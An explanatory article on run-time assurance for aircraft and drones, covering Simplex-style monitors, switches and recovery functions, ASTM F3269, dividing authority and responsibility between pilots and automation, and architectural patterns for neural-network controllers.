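# Run-time assurance for human-autonomy teams: how control moves between people and machines in safety-critical systems

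## What run-time assurance is and why control moves between people and machines

Run-time assurance (RTA) is a way of using a controller that nobody can fully verify in advance. A trusted monitor checks the system while it operates, and when the system is close to becoming unsafe, control passes to a trusted fallback that keeps it safe. Engineers developed the method mainly for aircraft, and most of the literature is still about aviation. The monitored controller may be a neural network, an autopilot whose buyer has never seen the source code, or a human pilot.

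Such a controller is worth putting up with because it is often the better one. *A Study on Run Time Assurance for Complex Cyber Physical Systems* (Clark, Koutsoukos and colleagues, 2013), a report for the US Air Force, mentions improved performance and operational efficiency under normal conditions. But good performance in testing does not demonstrate safety, and aviation regulators want safety demonstrated before the aircraft enters service.

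### Assurance before flight

The traditional approach is *design-time assurance*. The manufacturer works out what would happen if each system, component and piece of software failed, and produces evidence that each is sound enough for its task. Failures with worse outcomes must be rarer. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), sets the scale for large airliners. The last column below adds the design assurance level (DAL), which is how rigorous development normally has to be for each class under industry practice.

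| Worst effect of the failure | Allowed average probability per flight hour | Usual DAL |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic: multiple deaths, usually loss of the aircraft | about 1 in 1,000,000,000 or less | A |
| Hazardous: large loss of safety margin, a few serious or fatal injuries | about 1 in 10,000,000 or less | B |
| Major: significant loss of safety margin, possible injuries | about 1 in 100,000 or less | C |
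| Minor: slight loss of safety margin | about 1 in 1,000 or less | D |
| No safety effect | no requirement | E |

The regulatory term for the top row is "extremely improbable". The figure applies to each catastrophic failure condition separately, not to the aircraft as a whole. The International Federation of Airworthiness explains that it comes from a target of one accident in ten million hours from all systems together, divided among roughly a hundred conditions that could each cause a fatal accident. The FAA also requires that no single failure be catastrophic, however improbable that failure is.

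Engineers can estimate how often hardware will fail because they can measure how often its parts break. Redundancy makes failure much rarer. If two independent channels each fail once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same one-hour flight about once in ten billion flights. Software fails because of mistakes in it, which the FAA calls errors and distinguishes from the failures they may cause. Developers address errors through *development assurance*, a planned programme of work to find and correct mistakes in the requirements, design and implementation. The standard reference for airborne software is DO-178C. An FAA circular says it sets out objectives, activities for meeting them, and the evidence that they have been met. A development assurance level (DAL) therefore describes how carefully people built a system, not its measured failure rate.

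Learned software fits this scheme badly. The FAA concedes that exhaustive testing of complex, integrated systems may be impossible because nobody can determine all their states, so it accepts development assurance instead. Development assurance depends on requirements that engineers can trace into the code and back. A neural network gets its behaviour from training data, so its individual weights don't correspond to requirements that an engineer wrote. In *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) point to notable efforts to prove neural controllers safe, but judge that the complexity of these systems often rules out rigorous guarantees. Flying hours can't provide the missing assurance either, because one aircraft would need about 114,000 years of continuous flight to log a billion hours, and retraining the network would put the value of those hours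 in doubt.

Components were difficult to certify before machine learning, sometimes for mundane reasons. *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) describes a flight guidance system so complex that its makers could certify it only to Level C, although it gave steering commands to an autopilot certified to Level A. *ASTM F3269* (Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues) mentions car components with long service records whose makers cannot show compliance with aviation practice, and industrial parts whose source code is unavailable.

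### The architecture, part by part

Suppose a delivery drone flies along the edge of a town it must not enter, and a neural network steers it using camera images. In F3269, ASTM International's aviation standard on RTA, the network is the *complex function*, meaning the function that lacks the assurance its task requires. It is also the *primary controller*, meaning whoever or whatever normally commands the system. The manufacturer builds four assured components around the network.

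- The **input manager** takes in position readings from several sensors, checks them against one another and passes on only data that the other assured components can rely on. The network may use unvalidated camera images. The monitor may not, unless they have first gone through such a check.
- The **safety monitor** compares the drone's position and speed with a *trigger threshold*. If the drone flies at 10 metres per second and can brake at 2.5 metres per second squared, it needs 20 metres to stop. Half a second of delay costs another 5. The threshold must therefore lie at least 25 metres short of the town, with more added for wind and position error.
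- The **RTA switch** sends the network's commands to the motors until the monitor selects another source.
- The **recovery function** brakes and hovers. It will never deliver a parcel, but it is simple enough to verify.

In this example the monitor checks only the drone's behaviour, but Nagarajan and colleagues also describe a variant that inspects the complex function directly. Control may return to the network once the drone is back in its normal region, provided the designer has prevented "chattering", which is rapid switching between the two sources.

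Hobbs and colleagues describe an RTA mechanism more abstractly, as a function that takes the system's state, $x$, and the primary controller's desired command, $u_{des}$, and produces the command sent to the machine, $u_{act}$. Its first aim is to keep the system within its safety constraints and, subject to that, to keep $u_{act}$ as close as possible to $u_{des}$. A switch either passes the desired command or replaces it entirely, while other designs adjust the command just enough to make it safe.

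Run-time assurance (RTA) is attractive because the safety argument no longer depends on how the primary controller works internally. The controller can grow or change without making that argument harder, and the manufacturer need not repeat the verification after every update. The argument depends instead on *RTA coverage*, which means that every operating point must have a monitor that can detect a problem and a recovery function that can handle it. Where either is missing, the designer has to build it or forbid operation there.

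The assured components must also meet the assurance level that the complex function's task demands, according to Nagarajan and colleagues, so a Level A task needs a Level A monitor, switch and fallback. RTA thus shifts the burden of design-time assurance to a smaller, simpler set of components rather than removing it. It is less settled how much assurance the complex function itself still needs. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021) presents RTA as "an alternative to design-time assurance" for an unassured function. But in NASA's recommendations, *Runtime Assurance of Aeronautical Products*, Brat and Pai (2023) hold that RTA does not remove whatever assurance obligations the monitored system already had. Hobbs and colleagues likewise expect some confidence in the primary controller. The cautious view seems right because a controller that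 behaves unsafely every few minutes triggers the fallback just as often, and the fallback could fail each time.

### Monitoring, verification and assurance

Brat and Pai distinguish three terms that this literature uses almost interchangeably. *Run-time monitoring* is observing a system, its functions or its surroundings during operation. *Run-time verification* is monitoring in which the monitor formally checks what it observes. In *Establishing the Assurance Efficacy of Automated Risk Mitigation Strategies*, Neogi, Young and Dill explain that the monitor checks whether the record of the system's states so far satisfies a logical specification, and raises an alert if it does not. Run-time verification ends with the alert, and *run-time assurance* adds the response.

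Two accounts of RTA differ on whether a warning alarm counts as a response. Brat and Pai include alarms among the functions that monitoring may trigger. Hobbs and colleagues consider the ability to alter unsafe commands the critical feature of RTA, and an alarm cannot do that. The accounts agree only if someone hears the alarm and acts correctly in time. That person is then the recovery function, whether or not the designer specified one.

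### From Simplex to F3269

RTA began as a way to upgrade software. In *Dynamic control system upgrade using the Simplex architecture*, Seto, Krogh and colleagues (1998) aimed to change a control system's programs safely while it was running. Their Simplex architecture, developed at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, became the template for later work. Lui Sha, one of its designers, applied it to aerospace in 2001 under the motto "using simplicity to control complexity".

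Sha later used sorting as an illustration. Engineers have a slow sorting program that they have proved correct and a fast one that they cannot verify. The fast program runs first, under a time limit, and can rearrange the items but not add, delete or alter them. Checking whether a list is in order is quick. If the fast program finishes in time with a correct answer, the system uses it; otherwise it runs the slow program. The output is always correct, however bad the fast program is. A flight command cannot be checked for correctness in this way, so Simplex checks whether the aircraft would still be within its stability margin after obeying the command. Sha found the same principle in the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated normal controller and a second one based on the control laws of the older 747. Under the normal controller, the aircraft should stay within the envelope that the second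 controller can stabilise.

Clark and colleagues trace the term "run time assurance" to industry work by Barron Associates and Lockheed Martin as early as 2002. In 2013 they studied what a common framework for autonomous vehicles would need, from algorithms that guarantee safe bounds to the timing of the switch. ASTM published the first edition of F3269, its *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior of Unmanned Aircraft*, in 2017. Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) equated the standard's "complex function" with a learned component. The 2021 edition of F3269 dropped both "flight" and "unmanned" from its title. Nagarajan and colleagues, who worked on the revision, wanted an architecture that could also bound a sensor or an engine, and they saw uses for it in aircraft with pilots.

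### People in the boxes

The diagram fixes what each component does and leaves open what it is made of. A person can fill any of the boxes.

The most obvious role for people is as the primary controller. The US Air Force's automatic ground collision avoidance system takes control from an F-16 pilot who is about to hit the ground. In Sha's example, a hospital patient recovering from surgery presses a button for more morphine. The pump has to be safe whatever the patient does, and no one can verify the patient's behavior.

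People serve as monitors too. When Clark and colleagues wrote, California law required a human driver in Google's autonomous cars to watch the system and intervene if it failed. In flight tests of experimental aircraft, a safety pilot often notices the trouble, decides to take over and flies the recovery. Nagarajan and colleagues call this pilot a "catch-all recovery function". They also describe a learning autopilot for small aircraft with two layers of protection. The first is an automatic recovery function, and the second is the pilot, who can disengage the autopilot or take hold of the yoke.

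In the small drone that Neogi and colleagues studied at NASA, a person acts as the switch. When the onboard monitor gives an early warning, for example that the drone is nearing a no-fly zone, the drone holds its position until the operator decides how to proceed. If the alert is urgent, the drone lands immediately. The operator receives notice and may override the landing, as long as the radio link works.

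Some of these placements are easier to defend than others. Putting a person in the primary controller's role does not weaken the safety argument, because the argument never relied on that role; Sha remarks that the sorting guarantee would hold even if a human did the sorting. The other roles are supposed to be filled by assured components, and a pilot cannot be assured to Level A as software can. The FAA does not consider it feasible at present to quantify crew error. Instead, it accepts a judgement by engineers, pilots and human-factors specialists that the crew will recognise the indication and can respond in time without excessive workload. If they agree, the analysis may treat the corrective action as satisfactorily accomplished; otherwise, the designer must change the task or the system. This evidence is coarser than what software would need in the same role, and any design that relies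 on a person there has that weakness.

### Locus of control and the human-machine team

The *locus of control* is the person or machine that makes the safety-critical decision at a given moment. (In psychology, the phrase means a person's belief about what governs their life.) Neogi, Young and Dill describe a shift in this locus from the pilot to automated functions, and suggest that a pilot shortage may hasten it. They cite an industry estimate that up to 264,000 new pilots would be needed over a decade. In *Enabling Novel Collaborative Control Paradigms between Humans and Machines*, Neogi, Graydon and colleagues see the shift under way in electric aircraft that take off vertically. If the computer controlling the rotors of an eight-rotor aircraft fails catastrophically, it is unclear what a pilot could do. Yet certification rules are still based on the assumption that the aircraft is a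 tool used by a pilot who is responsible for its safety.

That shift happens between generations of aircraft. RTA also moves the authority to decide within a single flight, sometimes in a fraction of a second, and whoever holds it need not be operating the controls. While the NASA drone hovers after an early warning, the autopilot runs the motors but the operator makes the decision. On an urgent alert, the machine decides and the operator keeps a veto.

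Giving machines permanent control has a drawback that a probability table does not capture. A recovery function covers only what its designers foresaw, while pilots can sometimes handle failures that nobody planned for. Neogi and colleagues cite research on major incidents in which pilots prevented a possible catastrophe. Equipment malfunctions were a factor in 55% of these incidents, and in more than 45% of those cases no checklist or procedure existed for the malfunction.

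This explains the interest in keeping both. Neogi and colleagues define a *human-machine team* as one or more people and one or more machine agents working interdependently towards a collective goal. Members are interdependent when one's task depends on another's, or when the team's success or failure affects each of them. By their standard, a true teammate needs more freedom to act and more capacity to learn than current systems have, so many of today's RTA systems are closer to safety devices than to teammates. In a talk reported in Aerospace America's *Professor Amy Pritchett Calls for Team Autonomy to Safeguard Global Airspace* (2026), Pritchett, head of aerospace engineering at Penn State, criticised the field for stopping there and objected to treating autonomy as an independent actor that "grabs the controls" while people become passive overseers. A diagram with one switch can give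 that impression because only one source commands at a time, but a person who may have to take over needs to know what the machine has been doing long before the switch moves.

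## Deciding who does what: functions, authority and responsibility

How much a person needs to know depends on what the designer has left them to do and what they will have to answer for. The designer therefore starts by listing the functions, which are the jobs that somebody or something must do during the flight, such as keeping clear of other aircraft or choosing where to land. For each function, the designer records who performs it, who may override the performer and who answers for the outcome. Neogi and colleagues point out that a safety assessment cannot begin until the aircraft's functions are known, and those depend on whether parts of the aircraft will team with a pilot.

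Function, authority and responsibility often belong to different parties. When the small NASA drone lands in response to an urgent alert, the autopilot performs the landing, but the remote operator has the authority to override it and is responsible for it.

The override entry can easily overstate a pilot's control, because a pilot may be entitled to overrule an automatic function but have no chance to do so. Neogi and colleagues doubt that a design can rely on the pilot to correct a fault if there is too little time to respond, if the pilot cannot keep track of the situation, or if the necessary skills have faded. In those cases the accurate entry is "nobody", even if the manual gives the pilot authority to override.

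A function with a single entry for who performs it can also be shared between a person and a machine. Human-factors researchers describe such divisions with *levels of automation*. In 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens split a task into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A designer can automate each stage to a different degree. The collision-avoidance system on most airliners tracks nearby aircraft, works out which of them is a threat and tells the pilot to climb or descend, but the pilot flies the manoeuvre. For the choice of action, the three researchers used a ten-level scale. At level 5 the computer acts only if a person approves, at level 6 it gives the person a limited time to veto the action before it proceeds, and at level 10 it acts without regard to the person. The scale helps describe who acts, but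 it doesn't cover who answers for the result.

### When one party acts and another answers

An *authority-responsibility mismatch* arises when one agent has the authority to perform an activity and a different agent is responsible for its outcome. Ijtsma, Pritchett and Bhattacharyya (2015), in *Computational Simulation of Authority-Responsibility Mismatches in Air-Ground Function Allocation*, credit the idea to a 1985 article by David Woods. They define responsibility as organisational, regulatory and legal accountability, and authority as the requirement to carry out the task, which is narrower than permission to do so. A pilot who could take over from the autopilot but has not done so does not have authority in this narrower sense, which is a good reason to record overrides separately.

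Each mismatch creates a monitoring task for somebody. Suppose an autopilot is climbing to an assigned altitude. The captain will have to answer for it if the aircraft goes too high, so the captain needs to know the autopilot's target altitude, watch whether the aircraft levels off there, and step in if it doesn't. This work takes time and information, but it doesn't appear in a list of who performs what. Researchers distinguish *taskwork*, which someone has to do however the designer divides the functions, from *teamwork*, which a particular division creates. This kind of monitoring is teamwork, and Ijtsma and colleagues complain that most function allocation methods miss it because they cover only authority.

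US flight rules make mismatches between authority and responsibility hard to avoid. Under section 91.3, the pilot in command, including a remote pilot, is responsible for the flight however much of the flying is automatic. In the talk reported by Aerospace America (2026), Pritchett said that people can delegate authority to a machine and take it back, but "cannot delegate responsibility for the safe outcome". A pilot who hands a function to a machine therefore still has to monitor it.

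Ijtsma and colleagues simulated three aircraft approaching Amsterdam's Schiphol airport in two merging streams to see how much monitoring different divisions of authority and responsibility would require. They grouped the work into eight blocks, from speed control to handling unusual events, and assigned each block to either the flight crews or the air traffic controller. They tried five divisions of authority, ranging from the controller doing all the work to the flight crews doing all of it, and combined each with five divisions of responsibility. Authority and responsibility were divided the same way in five of the 25 combinations. In the other 20, the simulation added a monitoring action whenever one agent did work for which another was responsible.

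Giving the crews more authority raised their workload and lowered the controller's. But once the researchers counted monitoring as well, an agent's total load depended more on its responsibilities than on its authority. In one run, in which the crews had more authority than responsibility, the controller had periods of heavy monitoring that began 100, 180 and 480 seconds into the simulation, as well as a peak in workload between 350 and 480 seconds.

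The method partly determines this result. If every delegated action produces a monitoring action for the agent that remains responsible, delegation can't shorten that agent's task list. Real monitoring may take less work, since a controller can glance at several aircraft at once, or more, since the simulated monitoring actions were empty placeholders. By design, the simulated agents also worked instantly and without error, so any overload in the results must come from how the work is divided, and better training would not remove it.

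The simulation also showed that air and ground needed to exchange the most information when authority was split roughly evenly between them, because each side kept needing information that the other had set. Pritchett and Bhattacharyya (2016), in *Modeling the monitoring inherent within aviation function allocations*, present such simulations as a way to predict monitoring during design, when the division of authority is still easy to change.

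### ASTM's guide to recording the division

Aviation now has a standard procedure for this first step. ASTM's *Standard Guide for Exercising a Contextual Framework for Increasingly Autonomous Aviation Systems* (F3758-26, July 2026) gives methods for analysing how functions move between a human pilot and the aircraft's systems. The methods apply to a single function or to a whole activity, such as carrying passengers. ASTM proposed the guide as a follow-up to a 2019 report on terminology for autonomous flight.

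The analysis produces descriptions of the system that should be detailed enough for the regulator, crews, air traffic control, designers and safety engineers to assess the design. A manufacturer can use them in its early meetings with the FAA, where it has to explain what is unusual about the aircraft, and later when it writes requirements or looks for hazards. They also help show whether each agent's authority is in proportion to its responsibilities. For example, an operator who is responsible for a landing but has no means of stopping it has too little authority.

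The ASTM guide assumes one human pilot in command, on board or elsewhere. It does not explicitly consider operations in which people supervise several aircraft at once, and it leaves applicants to judge how far its methods apply there. In the United States, assuming a single pilot in command largely settles who is responsible before the analysis starts, because section 91.3 already makes that pilot responsible for the flight. Applicants still have to decide how much authority to give the machine and how to equip the pilot to work with that division of authority.

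The guide also does not advise manufacturers on which responsibilities to give to automation, so two manufacturers could follow it carefully and arrive at opposite divisions. ASTM states that the methods are not a means of compliance with any regulation, so completing the analysis does not by itself satisfy a certification requirement. This restraint is sensible because there is not yet enough evidence to support a general rule about what to automate, and a regulator can at least question a written division. The guide also leaves out cyber security for both onboard equipment and command links, which is more of a problem because whoever controls a remote pilot's link has the authority, regardless of how the table assigns it.

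### Dividing work by comparative strengths

Since ASTM doesn't say how to choose, designers need another principle. The oldest is to give each task to whichever party is better at it. It goes back to a 1951 report on air navigation and traffic control, which the psychologist Paul Fitts edited for the US National Research Council. The report listed what people did better than the machines of the time and what the machines did better.

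| People were better at | Machines were better at |
|---|---|
| Detecting faint sights and sounds | Responding quickly to control signals |
| Perceiving patterns | Applying great force smoothly and precisely |
| Improvising and using flexible procedures | Performing repetitive, routine tasks |
| Storing much information for long periods and recalling what is relevant | Storing information briefly and then erasing it completely |
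| Reasoning inductively | Reasoning deductively, including computation |
| Exercising judgement | Doing many complex things at once |

Some entries are now out of date, most obviously long-term storage, but the approach survives under the name "humans are better at, machines are better at". At a National Academies workshop, recorded in *Man vs. Machine or Man + Machine?* (2018), the steering committee still described allocating roles as exploiting the strengths of people and computers, though it wanted those strengths to be "symbiotic".

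Neogi and colleagues argue that such lists treat abilities as if they were the same in every design, with no theory of why people do well or badly at something. Updating the lists would not answer this objection. A pilot may miss a fault because human attention has limits, or because the designer put the relevant number on the third page of a menu. In the second case the remedy is a better display, and giving the task to a machine would address the wrong problem.

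The lists also treat tasks one at a time, although doing one task often prepares a person for another. A pilot who works out the fuel remaining at each waypoint knows roughly how far the aircraft can divert. Under the lists, the computer does this arithmetic because it is better at it, and the pilot chooses the diversion airport without the sense of range that came from doing the arithmetic. Neogi and colleagues warn that giving the machine everything it is good at can leave the person unable to intervene. They want designers to divide tasks in ways that preserve or improve people's ability to handle surprises.

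The same 1951 report is the usual source for the claim that people are bad at monitoring. Pritchett cited it in her talk when she said that "human operators are poor monitors". Neogi and colleagues point out that the report called people poor *passive* monitors, not poor monitors generally. In practice the two positions are close, because Pritchett's complaint was about having to sit and stare at a display. Paul Brinkmann, who also covered the talk, quotes her as saying she would love a machine to run the regular system checks and tell her if something is going wrong, and she did not want to end up as "the checklist follower".

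If people monitor poorly because they are watching passively, the designer can make the watching active, for instance by having the pilot predict the fuel figure before the computer shows it. Mismatches would be a reason to remove the person if people were poor at every kind of monitoring.

### The drone with the weak battery

Even an attentive monitor can miss problems. Pritchett's group at Penn State simulated a day of cookie deliveries by drone, with remote operators who could not see the aircraft. Neogi and colleagues report that five electric drones flew 30 missions, or 60 flights. The researchers gave one drone a degraded battery. If nobody noticed, that drone would eventually take off without enough energy to complete its flight.

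The group used the same simulation software as the Schiphol study and varied the number of agents, the limits on what each could handle and the division of authority and responsibility among them. Where authority and responsibility did not match, the software generated monitoring actions during the simulation. The researchers compared three forms of monitoring, which they called basic, full and extended, and measured the workload and information each required. They also looked at how often each form could detect the bad battery and how often it would raise a false alarm.

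None of the three was perfect. Accuracy varied significantly with the timing of the check and with who had which information, which is also the subject of Villa and Pritchett's *Computational Modeling of Monitoring within Human-Autonomy Teams with Distributed Information* (2022). For example, a check just after take-off comes too late to keep the drone on the ground, and an operator who sees only the current charge cannot tell that the battery has been draining faster than it did in the morning.

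Neogi and colleagues give no detection rates and do not rank the three forms, so their account supports the claim that monitoring falls short but does not show by how much. Boredom cannot explain why the monitors missed the fault, because they were computer models. The obstacles were workload, timing and the way the operation unfolded.

Accuracy also depends on what counts as a correct detection. A designer might count an alert as correct only when the drone can't complete its deliveries, or whenever the battery doesn't behave as an ideal model predicts. An alert about a slightly worn battery on a short route is a false alarm by the first test but correct by the second.

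Monitoring also competes with other work. When workload rose in the simulation, agents delayed their checks until the checks were too late to help. People have an extra reason to do this. A late delivery has immediate consequences, but skipping a check usually has none because most of the time nothing is wrong. Airlines deal with this through crew resource management, a set of working practices that explicitly requires pilots to monitor and cross-check each other. Neogi and colleagues suggest that drone operations may need an equivalent. A designer who finds a mismatch in the table therefore has to schedule the check and supply the data for it. Even then, the designer should expect some faults to get through.

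### What the division is for

Making aircraft fully autonomous would remove the need for such unreliable human monitoring. Neogi and colleagues regard it as unsettled whether full autonomy should be the goal, or whether the aim should be the division of work between people and machines that gives the most safety and resilience. If the goal is full autonomy, researchers should mainly study when machines will be ready to take responsibility for safety in complex and uncertain conditions, whereas finding the best division of work depends mainly on understanding how people and machines affect one another.

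Parts of the industry lean towards the first view. In Aerospace America's *Aviation standards group to address automation-centric design paradigm*, Wes Ryan of Northrop Grumman, who chairs ASTM's committee on autonomy in aviation, says the group wants to move the industry towards automation-centred design "to the extent mature technology allows". He adds that a human operator must still be able to perform their expected role, so the group is not calling for pilots to be removed now. A white paper that ASTM (2025) announced provides part of the legal basis for this move, arguing that an aircraft can meet airworthiness standards regardless of where or how its functions are performed, provided that it behaves safely and predictably.

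Pritchett holds the second view and objects to treating autonomy as an independent actor. In her talk she rejected the common argument that automation is needed because pilots cause so many accidents. She argued that pilots are involved in every accident because they are on board, trying to fix the problem. By her figures, about 20% of normal commercial flights have a technical malfunction, which the pilots usually handle as routine. Just over half of accidents involve a technical failure that the pilots could not resolve.

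These figures show that pilots make today's aircraft safer, which accident counts alone do not show. But those aircraft were designed on the assumption that a pilot would be there, so we cannot infer from the figures how a machine built to handle the same malfunctions would perform. Still, the second view is better supported for now. Neogi and colleagues expect new electric aircraft to rely on people to handle surprises for the foreseeable future, and there is little data on how people do this that could be used to build a replacement.

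Pritchett instead wants machines that report what they are doing and why, adapt when goals change, and request help as they approach their limits. Her model is a pilot who tells a colleague in advance that they will slow down if they meet turbulence. A machine that slowed down at the right moment without saying so beforehand would fly just as well, but its human colleague would not know what to expect. She says such interdependent systems are harder to design than independent ones. If a machine could reliably detect when it was nearing its limits, people would have much less need to watch it passively, but Pritchett says most current systems cannot do this.

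### A worked table: automated hover

Electric aircraft that take off vertically show how these choices interact. Earlier studies found that such aircraft can be hard to control as they slow down and lift shifts from the wings to the rotors. Engineers have therefore proposed an automated hover mode, and Neogi and colleagues list several versions. The mode might engage by itself below a certain groundspeed, control only how quickly the aircraft slows, or bring the aircraft to a stop at a chosen point.

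Suppose that a manufacturer combines the first and last of these, with one pilot on board. A simplified table might look like this.

| Function | Who performs it | Who may override | Who answers | Monitoring it creates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the hover point | Pilot | Nobody | Pilot | None |
| Engage hover mode below the set speed | Computer | Pilot | Pilot | Pilot checks groundspeed and the mode display |
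| Slow down to stop at the hover point | Computer | Pilot | Pilot | Pilot compares speed with distance remaining |
| Look out for people and obstacles | Pilot | Nobody | Pilot | None |
| Set the speed of each rotor | Computer | Nobody | Pilot | More than a pilot can do |

The automated functions in the second, third and last rows are all mismatches. Engaging the mode and slowing down both draw the pilot's eyes to the displays just when the pilot needs to look outside for obstacles. Each row looks reasonable by itself, so a reader has to compare them to see the conflict.

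The manufacturer could let the pilot engage the mode with a button. The pilot would then know that the mode is on, which would remove that mismatch, but a busy pilot might press the button late. Alternatively, the computer could control only the rate of slowing and leave the pilot to judge where the aircraft will stop. That is more work for the pilot, but it keeps them involved in the approach. The manufacturer can't determine from the table which version is safest, but can use it to decide what to test with pilots in a simulator. Having fewer mismatches isn't always better, because giving every function to the pilot would remove them all but restore the control problem that hover mode was meant to solve.

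In aircraft with computer-controlled rotors, the pilot's controls send requests to a computer, which calculates the commands for each rotor many times a second. The pilot is responsible for the flight but cannot follow or replace those commands, whatever buttons are provided. Only another machine could monitor this function and take over when it fails.

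## Choosing an architecture: who monitors whom and who takes over

For decades, aircraft designers have arranged machines to check and replace one another, reusing a handful of layouts known as *architectural patterns*. The 1996 edition of ARP 4754, the industry's guide to developing civil aircraft systems, listed five. *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues, 2023) examined how using a neural network for the complex function affects two of these patterns and the plainer design with no protection. The rotor computer is a hard test for any pattern because the aircraft will fall if the computer sends the wrong speeds or none.

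### Wrong output and no output

In a *single-channel* design, one component does the job alone. Nothing catches a wrong output or replaces a missing one, so the component must meet the whole safety requirement. A lone rotor computer would need DAL A, and the FAA's ban on catastrophic single failures would rule it out anyway. Fenn and colleagues find no broadly accepted way to estimate a neural network's failure rate and no agreed way to demonstrate assurance for one. They think a network might work alone only where the safety requirements are minimal.

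Installing a second copy of the network wouldn't help much. *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating mission-critical engineering, cites the nuclear industry's experience with digital controls, where the main worry about shared failures is a software fault present in every identical copy. The established defence is to design the second channel differently.

In an *active-monitor parallel* design, a monitor runs alongside the complex function and disconnects it, or marks its output as invalid, when the output looks wrong. Typically the monitor is assigned DAL A and the complex function DAL C, since the monitor can be much simpler. The system must be able to operate without the complex function's output, though. This is possible with an autopilot, because the pilot can fly by hand after the monitor disconnects it, but not with a controller that sets eight rotor speeds, which no pilot can do by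 hand.

Machine learning makes the monitor harder to build. The monitor of a conventional function can often estimate the correct output from the inputs, but with a neural network it may only be able to check that each output value is within range. Eight rotor speeds that are each within range can still combine to overturn an aircraft. The network may also perform badly in some conditions, which the monitor then has to detect. The monitor was trusted because it was simple, and each extra check makes it more complex and harder to verify.

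In a *backup parallel* design, a second function takes over when the complex function stops producing output. The complex function has to detect its own failure, suspend itself and alert the backup. ARP 4754A, the 2010 edition of the guide, allows the main function to be at DAL A and the backup at DAL C if the two are independent enough. Fenn and colleagues suggest that a designer could reverse these levels for a neural network, putting the conventional backup at DAL A. The less trusted component would then have to diagnose itself, and a network that produces a wrong output with high confidence will keep running. Fenn and colleagues know of little evidence that the software around such networks can do this diagnosis.

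Designers rarely use either pattern alone, and run-time assurance (RTA) is one way of combining them. An independent monitor checks for wrong output, and an assured recovery function provides output after the monitored function is disconnected. For the rotors, a separate computer could check whether a simple control law can still stabilise the aircraft, and switch to that law before that stops being possible. The recovery function can be a "limp home" mode that performs worse than the network, but how much worse depends on how often the aircraft will have to rely on it.

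Two channels and a switch do not always provide this protection. Fenn and colleagues discuss an experimental collision-avoidance system for drones in which neural networks handle most situations and a lookup table handles those where the networks do badly. At any moment only one channel can give the right answer, so losing a channel means losing the function in the situations it handles. Both channels therefore need the full assurance level. The networks mainly save memory and power, which is useful but does not make the system safer.

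### What the monitor can see

A monitor that checks the network's inputs needs a way to identify the ones the network handles badly. A monitor that checks only the outputs doesn't need this, but it has to assess whether a command is safe without access to the inputs that led to it. The designer could also give the monitor its own sensor. For example, if engineers trained a camera network in good visibility, a separate visibility sensor could alert the monitor when visibility is poor. This works for causes of trouble that engineers understand in advance. Many monitors that detect unfamiliar inputs are themselves machine-learned, so they can also handle some inputs badly.

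A monitor with separate sensors may also have a poorer view than the main system. Susmit Jha, John Rushby and Natarajan Shankar argued in 2020 that the main system's perception will surely be better resourced than the monitor's. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) offers a way round this for autonomous vehicles. RTA normally prohibits a monitor from using the network's output, but the paper derives conditions under which the monitor can do so and keep its formal safety guarantee. Such conditions are needed because a car's monitor risks little by braking for a pedestrian whom only the network has detected, but it must not release the brakes merely because the network detects nothing on the road.

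Even with a good monitor, the usual split between Level A and Level C may not be achievable. According to Fenn and colleagues, current practice sets three requirements when the monitor, switch and recovery function are at Level A. The network must reach at least Level C, the monitor must correctly detect every network failure in all operating conditions, and no network failure may disable the monitor. They think designers can protect the monitor by isolating it, but are unsure whether a network can reach Level C or whether any monitor can detect every network failure.

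The Level C requirement fits poorly with F3269, whose requirements set no minimum level for the complex function, although ASTM advises against using RTA to make up for poor design. A process standard for learned components might resolve this difference, but according to *GURU*, the aerospace standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE were still developing it in late 2026.

RTA suits learned controllers better than learned perception because the requirement for perfect detection is easier to meet for control. If a network steers the aircraft, the monitor can watch the aircraft's position, speed and attitude without considering how the network fails, because a dangerous steering error will show up in at least one of them. When a network that looks for obstacles misses one, however, the aircraft keeps flying normally towards it, and the monitor needs another source of information about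 obstacles to detect the mistake.

### Four arrangements of people and machines

All these patterns treat the components as machines, but F3269 explicitly allows a person to be the complex function or a recovery function. Its appendices contain worked examples with people in different roles, and one with no people.

In ground collision avoidance, the machine safeguards against failures by the pilot. ASTM calls the pilot the "unassured function" and says that a pilot's licence is a form of pedigree but does not fully cover the ways people fail. The monitor detects the danger and triggers the recovery, an autopilot flies it, and the pilot gets control back once the aircraft is heading clear of the ground. Because the system waits until impact is imminent, there is no time to consult the pilot. Wrong terrain data could make it fail, and it protects only against hitting the ground.

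Nagarajan and colleagues describe a learning autopilot with two layers of protection, in which one machine guards another and a pilot serves as the backup to both. If the automatic recovery goes wrong, the pilot has to notice, decide to intervene and take over. F3269 describes ways for the pilot to intervene but does not specify how much time the pilot should have, and the automatic recovery will already have used some of the time available.

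This second layer provides less protection than it appears to if both layers can fail for the same reason. A false airspeed reading could mislead the monitor and the recovery function, and the pilot may be looking at the same reading. Fenn and colleagues also point out that a design can take credit for a protective architecture only once. This suggests that a manufacturer that has already lowered the autopilot's required level because the pilot can disconnect it could not lower it again because of the RTA system.

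In a flight test with a safety pilot, a person guards the machine. In F3269's example, an experimental aircraft's controller uses a neural network to learn how the aircraft differs from the mathematical model used to design the controller. Safety pilots have guarded this aircraft for two decades, and they can deal with problems that no monitor was programmed to detect. But one person does the detection, decision and recovery that RTA normally gives to separate components, so a moment's distraction disables all three.

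The time available runs from the first sign of trouble to the point where even a good pilot could not save the aircraft. In the 2017 edition of F3269, ASTM counted human response time as part of the recovery time, so a slower pilot needs an earlier trigger. If a safety pilot takes two seconds to recognise a problem and act, an aircraft flying at 20 metres per second covers 40 metres in that time. Problems are harder to notice when the pilot can't see the aircraft and has to rely on a data link, and F3269's appendix treats flights within and beyond the pilot's sight separately.

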